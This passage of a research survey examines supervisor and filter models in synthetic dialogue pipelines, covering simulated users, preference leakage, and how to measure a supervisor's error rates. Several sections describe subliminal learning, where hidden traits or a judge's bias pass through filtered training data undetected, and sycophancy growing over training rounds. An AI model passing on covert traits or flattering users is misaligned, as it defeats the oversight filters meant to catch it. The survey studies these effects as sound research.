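Gong and colleagues then tried to fix these problems by adding instructions to the prompt. For each problem, they had GPT-4o write 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with the addition. One addition told the client not to recover just because the conversation was nearly over. Another gave each client circumstances such as few coping resources or a problem that one conversation can't solve.

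| Measure | Original prompt | Better prompt | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that end positively | 53% | 58% | 67% |
| Point at which recovery begins (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Share of improvement in the last fifth | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Divergence from ESConv's mix of courses | 0.083 | 0.041 | 0 |
| Turns using the two commonest strategies | 79.8% | 78.5% | 44% |
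| Strategy link (bits) | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| Emotion link (bits) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| Change in distress after a counsellor turn | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.041 |

The prompts improved the overall shape of the conversations and did little for the way one turn answers another. (Gong and colleagues give 34.6% for ESConv's two commonest strategies in this comparison, but their own breakdown gives 44%. The lower figure matches affirmation plus suggestions, the pair that dominates the synthetic conversations.)

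Some of these failures reflect the prompts more than the model. The addition on strategies was an instruction to mix six of the eight, leaving out self-disclosure and "other", which make up 32% of ESConv's turns. The older instruction to validate the client's feelings also stayed in place. The addition on responsiveness covered the counsellor's warmth but not strategies, so it wasn't a direct attempt to strengthen the strategy link. The gap in that link still narrowed by about a fifth, which would have counted as a partial repair under the 15% threshold that Gong and colleagues applied to newer models. With 100 conversations on each side, the change could also be noise.

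The new prompt helped less consistently on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The only measure that clearly improved on all three was the share of improvement in the last fifth of the conversation. In Sol's conversations, recovery began close to the human point with the original prompt (0.59) but too early with the new one (0.43). With the original prompt, the newer models were also further from ESConv's mix of courses than GPT-4o was (divergences of 0.30–0.53, compared with 0.08), so a stronger generator evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself.

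Qi and Inaba trained a model on 1,006 sessions in which human counsellors played both roles, and used it to plan each conversation as a sequence of acts, such as an open question followed by hesitation. Another model then wrote out the plan. On a five-point scale, two judging models gave these dialogues an average of about 4.2, compared with 2.4 when a model only lengthened the original dialogue. Dialogues written from a plan made for an unrelated dialogue scored 3.4, so more than half of the gain came from having any plan of this kind. The judges rated completeness and quality, but not whether the clients behaved like people.

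### Simulated users who are too easy to please

Simulated users show a narrow, skewed range of behavior. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took about 1,000 real chatbot conversations on 16 subjects, from cybersecurity to songwriting, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. It compares real and simulated users on eight dimensions: intent, feedback, emotion, personal details, knowledge, message length, language and errors.

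The simulated users mostly gave much more positive feedback, expressed more joy and revealed more about themselves than real users did. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to play a human user and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task.

These personas also made disclosure less realistic. The distance between real and simulated users in the kinds of personal details they revealed rose from 58.0 to 91.5 for GPT-5.2, and it also rose for the other two prompted models. A model given a detailed profile seems prone to using all of it. A supervisor that checks each turn against the profile could strengthen this tendency, although Liu and colleagues had no supervisor and didn't test this.

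Here too, wording was a poor guide to how closely simulators behaved like real users. On a standard measure of vocabulary variety, the prompted simulators scored 112–153 and the real users 59. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, scored only 21, but it came much closer than the prompted simulators to the way real users gave feedback and disclosed information. UserLM had an advantage, because some of the test conversations came from the collection it was trained on.

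Simulated users inflate an assistant's test results when they are easier to deal with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with 451 people who played the same role in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers gave complete information earlier, rarely pushed back after an error, and made the assistant look more successful. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The people were acting out written instructions, so real customers may be even harder to deal with.

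### Training on more human data

*DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated users with real users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. When prompted general models simulated the users, they were so compliant that the chatbot made far fewer visible mistakes than it did with real users. Zhu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.3-70B on real sessions to simulate users, which brought the rate of mistakes close to the rate with real users but did not steadily increase variety.

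| User | Distinct two-word sequences | Similarity to real users (MAUVE, maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 87.2% | – |
| Kimi-K2, prompted | 85.1% | 0.118 |
| Trained on 10,000 sessions | 75.6% | 0.936 |
| Trained on 40,000 sessions | 78.2% | 0.919 |
| Trained on 160,000 sessions | 72.8% | 0.944 |
| 160,000 sessions and three rounds of DIAL | 84.1% | 0.974 |

Variety rose between 10,000 and 40,000 sessions and fell at 160,000. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to mode collapse, in which a model learns common patterns at the expense of rare ones. But they computed distinct sequences within each session, so the figures measure how much users repeat themselves, not how similar they are to one another. MAUVE, which compares the simulated messages as a group with the real ones, was highest at 160,000. There was only one simulator of each size, so some of the rise and fall may also be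 due to chance.

Kimi-K2 varied its wording almost as much as real users did, but otherwise hardly resembled them. A builder who chose a model only by how many distinct sequences it produced would have chosen the wrong one.

DIAL restored much of the lost variety by adding a discriminator, a second model that served as a kind of critic. It learned to tell real sessions from simulated ones and updated its prediction after every user message. The simulator wrote eight alternatives for the two messages that most clearly revealed a session as simulated, and was trained to prefer the one that looked most real. After three rounds, Zhu and colleagues' own annotators picked the real session from a pair 55% of the time, down from 67%, where guessing would give 50%.

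Like a supervisor, the discriminator evaluates every turn, but it learns its standard from real conversations instead of a written rubric, and its outputs change the simulator rather than the dialogue. Its success suggests that reviewing turns doesn't have to make the data less varied, provided that the reviewer has learned how real conversations vary.

### Separating the generator from the supervisor

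Most of these datasets had no turn-by-turn supervisor. SimPsyDial's pipeline used a fixed rule to reject counsellor replies that were too long or contained lists. For CACTUS, GPT-3.5 scored finished dialogues, and 86.3% passed the filter. Gong and colleagues describe no model that approved turns one by one in any of the datasets. The comparisons therefore show that synthetic dialogue is narrow without a supervisor, but they can't show that supervisors cause the narrowness or that adding one would fix it.

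To separate the generator's effect from the supervisor's, a builder would need human sessions and at least two synthetic sets based on the same clients, one with a supervisor and one without. The synthetic sets would have to use the same generator, prompts and length limits. The difference between the human sessions and the unsupervised set would then measure the generator's narrowness, and the difference between the two synthetic sets would measure the supervisor's effect. For example, if the variety of distress courses were 1.08 in the human sessions, 0.80 without the supervisor and 0.70 with it, the generator would account for 0.28 of the loss and the supervisor for 0.10.

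A third set of conversations, in which rejected turns are resampled without comments from the supervisor, would show whether the supervisor affects the data mainly by rejecting turns or by requesting specific changes. The builder would also have to record which clients' conversations the pipeline discarded, because otherwise the loss of difficult cases would look like a change in style.

In *PAIR-SAFE*, Kim and colleagues had supervised and unsupervised counsellors continue the same real sessions. This provides most of the material for a comparison with human conversations, but nobody has reported how the supervisor affected the variety of courses the clients' conversations took. Chu and colleagues' supervisor made dialogues between simulated villagers more varied, but they had no dialogues from a human village for comparison.

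Such a test should measure both variety and similarity to human conversations, because one can fall while the other rises. For example, a supervisor that made PsychEval's overly changeable clients steadier might make the conversations less varied but more realistic.

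## Training experiments on supervised and filtered data

The most practical test of a supervisor is to train one model on the data it approved and another on the same data before review. Few teams have done this with dialogue, and most of those used a filter, which drops bad material without asking for a revision. Much of the other evidence comes from images, computer tasks and lists of numbers, so it shows what can happen to a trained model but not how large the effect would be with conversations.

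### What a filter adds

In *SynthRL*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer mathematics questions about images. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote easy questions into harder ones with the same answer. The verifier was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they were about to train. It attempted each new question 16 times. They added the question to the training set if at least four attempts reached the known answer and the number of correct attempts was at least two lower than for the original question.

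The model averaged 56.5% on five tests when trained on about 4,000 human-made questions alone. Adding verified questions raised the average to 57.2%, while adding unverified ones lowered it to 55.8%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the verifier instead, the average was 55.7%, no better than with no verifier. Wu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, because another model's success rate poorly predicts which questions the trained model finds hard. The differences are small, and the paper reports no margins of error. The researchers also chose each model's best checkpoint using the same five tests.

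*Terminal-Universe* (2026) applied a similar filter to records of software agents working at a computer terminal. The filter discarded half of the records, made almost no difference to scores on one set of tasks, and raised scores on a harder set by about two points. Each score has a stated spread of two to three points, so even the larger gain is uncertain. Getting the same performance from half the data is still useful.

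*The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent in dialogue. GPT-4.1-mini wrote conversations between users and a service assistant, and small models were trained on them to recognise the user's intent in each turn, such as changing a booking. GPT-4.1 filtered the training data by guessing the intent of each user turn and excluding turns where its guess differed from the intent given to the generator.

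| Training data | Score without the filter | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions about images | 55.8 | 57.2 |
| Terminal tasks, first set | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| Terminal tasks, harder set | 53.2 | 55.4 |
| Trip-planning dialogues | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Public set of service dialogues | 74.8 | 76.8 |

The dialogue rows show accuracy on human conversations for a classifier based on Llama. The filter also improved a second classifier, and it added 1.2 to 2.8 points in every combination of the two classifiers, two datasets and two measures. These gains came even though the filter's own labels were mediocre. On real trip-planning turns, they averaged 84% recall but only 58% precision across the intents, so the filter probably discarded many sound turns along with the mislabelled ones.

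This is good evidence for checking labels, but only indirect evidence for supervising what speakers say. The filter made one well-defined check, and the trained models classify turns instead of writing them. A model trained to write replies could also have picked up the kind of wording the filter tended to approve, which a classifier can't reveal.

*MedSynth* (2025) tested a pipeline that writes dialogues between doctors and patients, in which one agent judges the scenarios behind the dialogues rather than their turns. It generated 246 samples with GPT-4o as the judge, 246 with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, and 246 with no judge, then trained models on each set to turn a dialogue into a clinical note. Compared with using GPT-4o, both switching to Llama and removing the judge led to worse notes. Both the presence and the choice of judge therefore mattered, at least on this small sample, though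 a language model scored the notes.

Ge and colleagues evaluated their synthetic ambulance dialogues with a more objective task, training models to predict a patient's diagnosis as the conversation unfolds. They tested the models on 60 real conversations, and training on both the synthetic dialogues and 89 real ones gave the best overall results. That comparison tested the dataset as a whole, without isolating the effect of the checkers. The two checkers that could block a dialogue also follow fixed rules, so the result provides little evidence about supervisors that run on language models.

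### When the final grader is related to the data's author

A language model used as a judge can favour a model because it was trained on the judge's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students in pairs. This bias differs from self-preference, which concerns a judge's own text, because the student wrote the text being judged.

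Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and let A(i, j) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score for two models is the average of

[W(i, i) − A(i, j)] / A(i, j)  and  [W(j, j) − A(j, i)] / A(j, i)

If each judge gave its own student a win rate of 62% and the other judge gave that student 38%, the score would be 24%. For students based on Mistral-7B, the actual score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The score measures only how far two judges differ, so it would miss a preference that they shared, and the zero doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama were unbiased.

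The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant:

| Relationship between the data's author and the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

A supervisor may write part of the data or only choose what stays in it. Li and colleagues tested something close to the second case. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and had the related model only choose the better answer. The score fell to 5.2%, from 23.6% when the related model wrote the answers. The training method also changed, which may explain part of the drop, but the result suggests that a supervisor passes on its preferences much less by approving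 turns than by writing them. The supervisor in *Note2Narr* writes its corrections directly into the dialogue, so it is closer to the 23.6% case.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students, although a small classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. A judge may therefore favour a style it can't identify. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing. This suggests it could be a problem for counselling dialogue, where most of the criteria are matters of opinion.

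If the final evaluator is related only to the generator, it will overrate the trained model, but a comparison of data made with and without the supervisor may still be valid because the generator's style is in both datasets. If the evaluator is related to the supervisor, the comparison is biased because only one dataset reflects the supervisor's preferences. The *MedSynth* result could be inflated in this way if its evaluator was closely related to GPT-4o. An unrelated evaluator, or preferably a human one, removes this bias from the score, but errors shared by the generator and supervisor remain in the data.

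### Traits that pass through a filter

A filter can only remove what it can detect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait to another model through data that has no visible connection with the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any output that contains something other than these numbers. A student model trained on the remaining outputs, without seeing the instruction, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

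The filter works as intended, but the trait is in the teacher's choice of numbers, where no reader would look for it. The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, probably because small changes in output then correspond to the same internal changes in both.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared only when the student was trained with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of updating all of the model's weights, and only if the add-on was neither too small nor too large. The prompt mattered too. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

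Later experiments suggest that the effect is not limited to number lists. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new training tasks it tested. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on ordinary sentences paraphrased by a teacher with a hidden preference. The students acquired the preference even though a language-model judge checked that each paraphrase kept its meaning and further filters removed hints of the preference. This is the closest case to a supervisor approving text for its content, although the text consisted of single sentences and the generator, rather than the supervisor, had the trait.

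A supervisor can also pass its own preferences to the student through its choices. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a judge instructed to love cats picked the best and worst. Training on those choices with DPO raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points over a control. When the student trained only on the winning lists, as it would on filtered data, the rise was 0.9 points.

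Even the smaller figure may overstate the risk from an ordinary supervisor. Magistrali and colleagues scored each list by how much more likely it was under the cat-loving judge than under a neutral one, so the scores reflected almost nothing but the bias. A real supervisor also responds to grammar, relevance and tone, which would normally affect its verdicts much more than a bias would.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, left all of that in. Their student models, with one to two billion parameters, generated invented syllables or numbers and were trained on a single judge's full score. Of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, 17 showed a reliable shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the animal that the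 student actually named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

They also report that judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed those tendencies on to the students' answers. However, these judges scored text by the probability they assigned to it, while a dialogue supervisor usually gives a verdict based on written criteria. Nobody has yet shown that such verdicts transmit hidden traits in a dialogue pipeline.

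In *SynthRL*, the best verifier was the student's own base model, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two verifiers did different jobs. *SynthRL*'s verifier attempted problems whose answers were already known, and its attempts measured what the student could do. Kim and Choi's judge supplied a preference. A builder could reasonably use the student's own model to estimate difficulty and an unrelated model to judge the quality of replies.

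### Variety in the training data

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested whether training on data from several generators keeps a model's output varied. They took a set of questions with human answers and made two synthetic versions, one with answers from a Llama model alone and one with answers from four model families. They then trained Llama models on each version and on the human answers.

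Perplexity is low when a model finds a text predictable. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama's own answers had an average perplexity of 1.30. The average was 1.26 for the student trained only on Llama data, 1.38 after training on data from four model families, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Mixing model families therefore made the answers slightly less predictable than the original Llama's, but still much more predictable than those of the student trained on human answers.

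The mixture also made the students better at predicting human text and a little less biased as judges. The 8-billion-parameter model's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.258 to 0.193 after training on Llama data, to 0.159 after training on the mixture, and to about zero after training on human data. Builders therefore have a reason to choose their supervisor model carefully, since a judge trained on one model's text kept more of its bias.

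The 70-billion-parameter student gave more answers that were both harmful and well written when its training data came from several large models instead of one. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that the models' different ways of refusing may have given the student conflicting signals. Their experiment used single questions and no supervisor. A supervisor from a second model family would add a second source only in the turns it rewrites, and all of its rewrites would have the same voice.

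Abbasiantaeb and colleagues found that varying the style of dialogues mattered more than varying their topics. They gave the generator a writing style for each user, such as formal, aggressive or short keywords. In all eight comparisons, adding styles without a filter improved on the plain dialogues by more than the filter did, though sometimes only slightly. In the largest case, trip-planning accuracy rose from 66.0% to 75.1% with styles, compared with 68.8% with the filter. Varying the topics instead helped one classifier and made the other worse.

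One of their tests shows why a uniform style is risky. When all the training data were synthetic, the classifier averaged an F1 score of 0.84 on two chosen intents. (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.) When they replaced the data for every other intent with human turns, the score on those two fell to 0.38. The classifier had apparently learned to treat the language model's style as a sign of those two intents, which failed when real people expressed them.

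A supervisor could create the same shortcut. If it mostly rewrites angry customers, for example, its phrasing will appear mostly in angry turns, and a model trained to detect anger may learn to detect that phrasing instead. This is an inference, because Abbasiantaeb and colleagues did not vary style through a supervisor. They did use models to rewrite each user's turn after generation so that it sounded more human. One of these models changed the user's intent in about 7% of cases, and in most comparisons, classifiers trained on the rewritten data performed worse than those trained on data that had varied styles from the start.

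Real conversations can be far more useful than their number suggests. In *TurnTurk-GPT*, Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a small Turkish model to predict when a speaker has finished, so that a voice assistant can answer at the right time. They had 1,625 synthetic dialogues and six recorded conversations, and tested each version of the model on recordings it had not trained on.

| Training data | Average precision (guessing scores 0.037) |
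|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.082 |
| Real only | 0.116 |
| Both mixed together | 0.120 |
| Synthetic first, then real | 0.148 |

The model trained only on synthetic dialogue was the weakest, and did worse than a Turkish language model with no training for the task (0.130). Training on synthetic data and then real data did better than training on real data alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with only six recordings the margins of error are wide.

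Bayrak and colleagues blame the way the dialogues were written. The synthetic turns were short, complete sentences averaging 8.7 words, while real turns averaged 26.9 words and contained pauses, corrections and restarts, which make the end of a turn hard to predict. The study did not test a supervisor, but one that enforces short messages, as in *FinToolSyn*, would make this problem worse. A supervisor for this task would have to reject turns that lack the irregularities of real speech.

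### Repeated rounds of generation and training

In some pipelines, such as AMIE's, the trained model writes the next round of data. The best-known risk of this is model collapse. Schaffelder and Gatt recount that Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained models repeatedly on their own outputs and found that the models gradually lost the ability to represent human text. Other work that year found that repeated training reduced variety in vocabulary and grammar more than variety in meaning. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that keeping real data alongside the synthetic data can prevent collapse, so the risk applies mainly to pipelines that replace human text altogether.

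*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait grows from round to round when each model writes the training data for the next. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The models were given one of seven traits, including sycophancy and superstitious optimism. When every new model started from the same original weights and learned only by imitating its predecessor's text, the trait usually held steady or faded.

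Trait growth was rare and hard to reproduce. Traits grew in 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents. In the version that used chat replies, superstitious optimism grew with 24 initial examples but faded with 26. Ten repeats of the 24-example run with new random seeds all failed to reproduce the growth, although sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats. When a trait grew, the text usually deteriorated too, in one case into strings of lucky emojis.

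Continual DPO was the exception. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, often while the text stayed coherent. Each round treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's and continued training from the latest weights. The growth mostly stopped when each round restarted from the original weights.

Hidden traits seem to behave much like visible ones. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits that the first student acquired subliminally faded slowly over later generations.

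These results don't contradict model collapse, because a trait can hold steady while the rest of the model's output becomes less varied. They also come from single-turn prompts and small datasets, with at most about a thousand new examples per round in the chat experiments described here.

No step in the imitation experiments selected the text, which is their more important limitation for supervised dialogue. A supervisor with a steady preference would shift the data in the same direction every round. Suppose 20% of a model's turns flatter the user, and the supervisor approves 90% of flattering turns and 75% of the rest, with rejected turns resampled. By the selection formula, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of 1.2 each round. If each new model reproduced its training data exactly, 61% of turns would be flattering after ten rounds.

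Imperfect imitation might cancel some of that growth, as it did for most traits in Roe and colleagues' runs. Restarting from the original weights would not stop the growth on its own, because the preference would remain in the approved data. Adding human conversations in every round would dilute the preference, as long as they bypass the supervisor.

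## How the supervisor's judgements are checked

To predict how a supervisor will shift the data, a builder has to know how often it approves each kind of turn and how often it is wrong. Measuring this requires people to read both approved and rejected drafts and judge which are sound. The pipeline therefore has to save rejected drafts, even though no later step uses them.

### Agreement with people

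Suppose people label 100 turns and find 90 sound and 10 flawed. The supervisor has already given its verdicts on the same turns:

| Supervisor's verdict | Sound turns | Flawed turns |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 88 | 8 |
| Rejected | 2 | 2 |

The supervisor agreed with the human reviewers on 90 of 100 turns. Because only 10 turns were flawed, approving every turn would also have produced 90% agreement. The supervisor approved 98% of the sound turns (its true approval rate) but rejected only 2 of the 10 flawed ones (a true rejection rate of 20%). Its review reduced the flawed share from 10% of drafts to 8.3% of approved turns.

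Cohen's kappa is a common measure that allows for agreement by chance. If P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected from two raters who hand out the same numbers of approvals and rejections at random, then

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here the people call 90% of turns sound and the supervisor approves 96%, so P_e is 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.868, and kappa is 0.24. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so 0.24 is cause for concern. But it doesn't show which kind of mistake the supervisor is making. A supervisor that rejected all ten flawed turns and ten sound ones would also agree with people 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62.

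Kappa also changes with the share of flawed turns, even if the supervisor's two rates stay the same. The supervisor in the table would have a kappa of 0.18 if half the turns were flawed and 0.11 if 1% were. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. One study described in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) had 80% raw agreement, which is lower than that of the supervisor in the table, but a much higher kappa of 0.59.

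When one label is very common, kappa can fall to around zero even when raters almost always agree. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) had two groups of people rate multi-turn medical conversations. On one measure of quality, their scores were identical 97% of the time, but kappa was −0.01 because more than 90% of conversations received the top score. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found the same effect when Gemini 3 Flash judged coding agents. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.85 on one kind of violation and slightly below zero on two rare kinds.

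For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa and reports raw agreement alongside PABAK and Gwet's AC1, two statistics that fall less when one label dominates. But they are no better for checking a supervisor. The supervisor in the table scores 0.80 on PABAK and 0.89 on AC1, and one that approved everything would get the same scores to two decimal places. The true approval and rejection rates do distinguish the two supervisors.

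Averages across criteria can also hide poor agreement on individual ones. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A builder with only the overall figures wouldn't know which criterion to rewrite.

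A supervisor should also be tested on the same kind of input it receives during generation. The *PAIR-SAFE* supervisor, for instance, passed its validation on whole counselling sessions but receives only four turns at a time during generation.

### Why a balanced sample gives the wrong rates

Supervisors usually approve most drafts, so a random sample contains few rejections. Labelling equal numbers of approved and rejected turns solves this only if the builder then weights the results to match the actual share of each.

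In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on tasks across 35 simulated services, such as email and calendars, and used language models to judge the results. To check the judge that decides whether an assistant followed its instructions, they reviewed ten passes and ten failures from each of nine categories of instruction. They upheld all 90 passes and overturned 11 of the 90 failures, so they agreed with the judge in 93.9% of cases.

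This figure doesn't estimate the judge's overall error rate, because the sample contained equal numbers of passes and failures, whatever their real proportions. If the sample's error rates for passes and failures held across all verdicts, 1.2% of verdicts would be wrong if 90% were passes, and 11% if 90% were failures.

The distortion is much larger for the true rejection rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 200 of them flawed, the weaker supervisor approved 768 sound and 150 flawed turns and rejected 32 sound and 50 flawed ones. If people labelled equal numbers of approved and rejected turns, they would find flaws in about 16% of the approved turns and 61% of the rejected ones. The true rejection rate calculated from this sample would be about 79% (61 of every 77 flawed turns), but the actual rate is 25% (50 of 200).

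To correct this, the builder counts each approved turn in the sample as 9.18 turns, since 100 sampled turns represent 918, and each rejected turn as 0.82. The totals are again about 150 missed flaws and 50 caught. With weighting, an uneven sample gives a more precise estimate than a random one of the same size. Labelling 300 approved and 100 rejected turns would put this supervisor's true rejection rate between about 20% and 31%, while labelling 400 random turns would put it between about 16% and 34%.

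Yang, Gun and colleagues also audited 200 randomly chosen attempts. The judge that read the assistant's final message agreed with reviewers in 92 of 100 cases, but it passed 6 of the 38 messages that the reviewers considered failures. Some of its mistakes occurred because it read only that message. It couldn't check claims against what the assistant had done, and it failed two correct answers that the assistant had given earlier in the conversation.

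Correcting all the judges' errors changed only 8 of the 200 overall results. An attempt had to pass every check, so another check had often already failed the attempt. A dialogue pipeline with one supervisor has no other check to catch its errors. The reviewers saw the judge's verdict and explanation while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

### What MEDAL's supervisor let through

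Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) built a turn-by-turn supervisor in *MEDAL* and then checked its output with a stronger model and with people. In their pipeline, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-27B receives a scene, a persona, a mood and one of six languages, and plays a person chatting casually with a chatbot. Eight open models play the chatbot and receive only the conversation.

Gemini 2.0 Flash supervises only the user's messages. It checks that each message is natural, short and not repetitive, and that the user isn't giving advice like an assistant. It answers yes or no, and includes a brief explanation with each no for the generator to use in its revision.

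The loop allows up to ten attempts at the first message, which was enough to start every dialogue, and up to five at each later message. Mendonça and colleagues report a 90% pass rate with the five-attempt limit but do not specify whether it refers to messages or dialogues. If every attempt at a message fails, the dialogue ends. Generation with the loop took up to four times as many model calls.

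The pipeline produced 38,400 dialogues, exactly the number of combinations of 400 scenes, 2 user models, 6 languages and 8 chatbots. Dialogues that ended early therefore seem to have stayed in the dataset. If so, the kinds of user whose turns the supervisor approved less often have shorter conversations. A count of discarded dialogues would not reveal this selection bias, because the pipeline discarded none at this stage.

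When Mendonça and colleagues skimmed the results, they found simulated users acting as the chatbot and messages that mixed languages. They had a stronger model, GPT-4.1, check every dialogue for these faults. It flagged 6.44% of the dialogues, including 4.68% for role confusion, and removing the flagged ones left 35,927 dialogues.

The supervisor missed these cases of role confusion even though it had explicit instructions to reject users who behaved like assistants. The 6.44% isn't the full residual error rate, because GPT-4.1 checked for only two kinds of fault and may have missed some cases or removed sound dialogues.

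Annotators with a background in linguistics then rated how human the simulated user seemed in 600 of the remaining dialogues. 98% of these dialogues received 4 or 5 out of 5, even counting the lower score where there were two annotators. But agreement between annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Almost every score was high, which lowers alpha for the same reason that it lowers kappa, so the low alpha doesn't mean that the annotators disagreed badly. It does mean that the scores are a poor guide to which dialogues were less human than others. All 600 dialogues had passed both the supervisor and GPT-4.1, so the ratings don't show how many good messages the supervisor rejected.

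### Lapses of empathy and common sense

The same annotators labelled eight kinds of fault in the chatbots' replies, and Mendonça and colleagues used these labels to test twelve judges. The judges recognised fault-free dialogues about as well as people did, and were close to human performance at detecting false statements and repetition.

The judges did much worse at detecting a lack of empathy or common sense. Even the best had an F1 score below 0.4 on these faults, mostly because they missed so many of them. One annotator flagged a French reply that recommended removing spilled coffee from a keyboard with a spatula or a bread knife. The reply is fluent and on topic, so detecting the fault requires reasoning about what would happen if someone tried it.

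Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had served as the supervisor, was one of the twelve models tested. Its overall scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.37, the second lowest result. The highest was 0.49, for OpenAI's o3.

Current judges may do better than these results suggest, since all twelve tested date from 2025 or earlier. But judges may miss a larger share of faults in ordinary data than in this benchmark. Mendonça and colleagues chose many of the dialogues because GPT-4.1 had found a fault in them, so the benchmark contains fewer of the faults that GPT-4.1 can't detect. Adding "shows empathy" to a supervisor's criteria doesn't ensure that the supervisor can judge empathy. It could approve most lapses, and its high approval rate would look like evidence that the dataset is empathetic.

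### Faults between turns, and verdicts that nobody used

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated quality check with human review of an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of 100 multi-turn conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automated check marked none of the conversations as failing.

This was partly due to the design of the scoring form and the final check. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart, but the scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The final check did not use the scores, because its software could fail a conversation only if the assistant crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule.

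The zero rejection rate therefore reflects how the pipeline was set up rather than the judge's ability. The notes don't give the judge's true rejection rate either, because some may have been false alarms. A builder could have found the fault in minutes by sending through a conversation with an obvious mistake and checking whether the pipeline stopped it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the judge was better at detecting faults within one turn, such as an invented statistic, than faults that appear only when turns are compared. In one case, a customer asked for the price of a flat white, then asked two questions about caffeine and strength, and then told the assistant to confirm the order. To judge the assistant's response, a supervisor has to check it against what was on offer three turns earlier.

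### Planting errors

Serious flaws are often so rare that a random sample contains only a handful. A builder can create as many examples as needed by adding serious flaws to turns that people have approved.

In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the judge in a pipeline that generates computer tasks. They took tasks that people had confirmed as successful and made two kinds of variant. Near-misses contained a small but real failure, such as saving a file under almost the right name or in a similar-looking folder. Harmless variants changed something irrelevant, such as the window size or the number of open tabs.

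The judge accepted 12% of the near-misses and 94% of the harmless variants. The second figure matters as much as the first, because a judge could reject the near-misses by rejecting everything unusual. In a separate check of 100 ordinary cases, the judge's verdict matched human judgement in 88.

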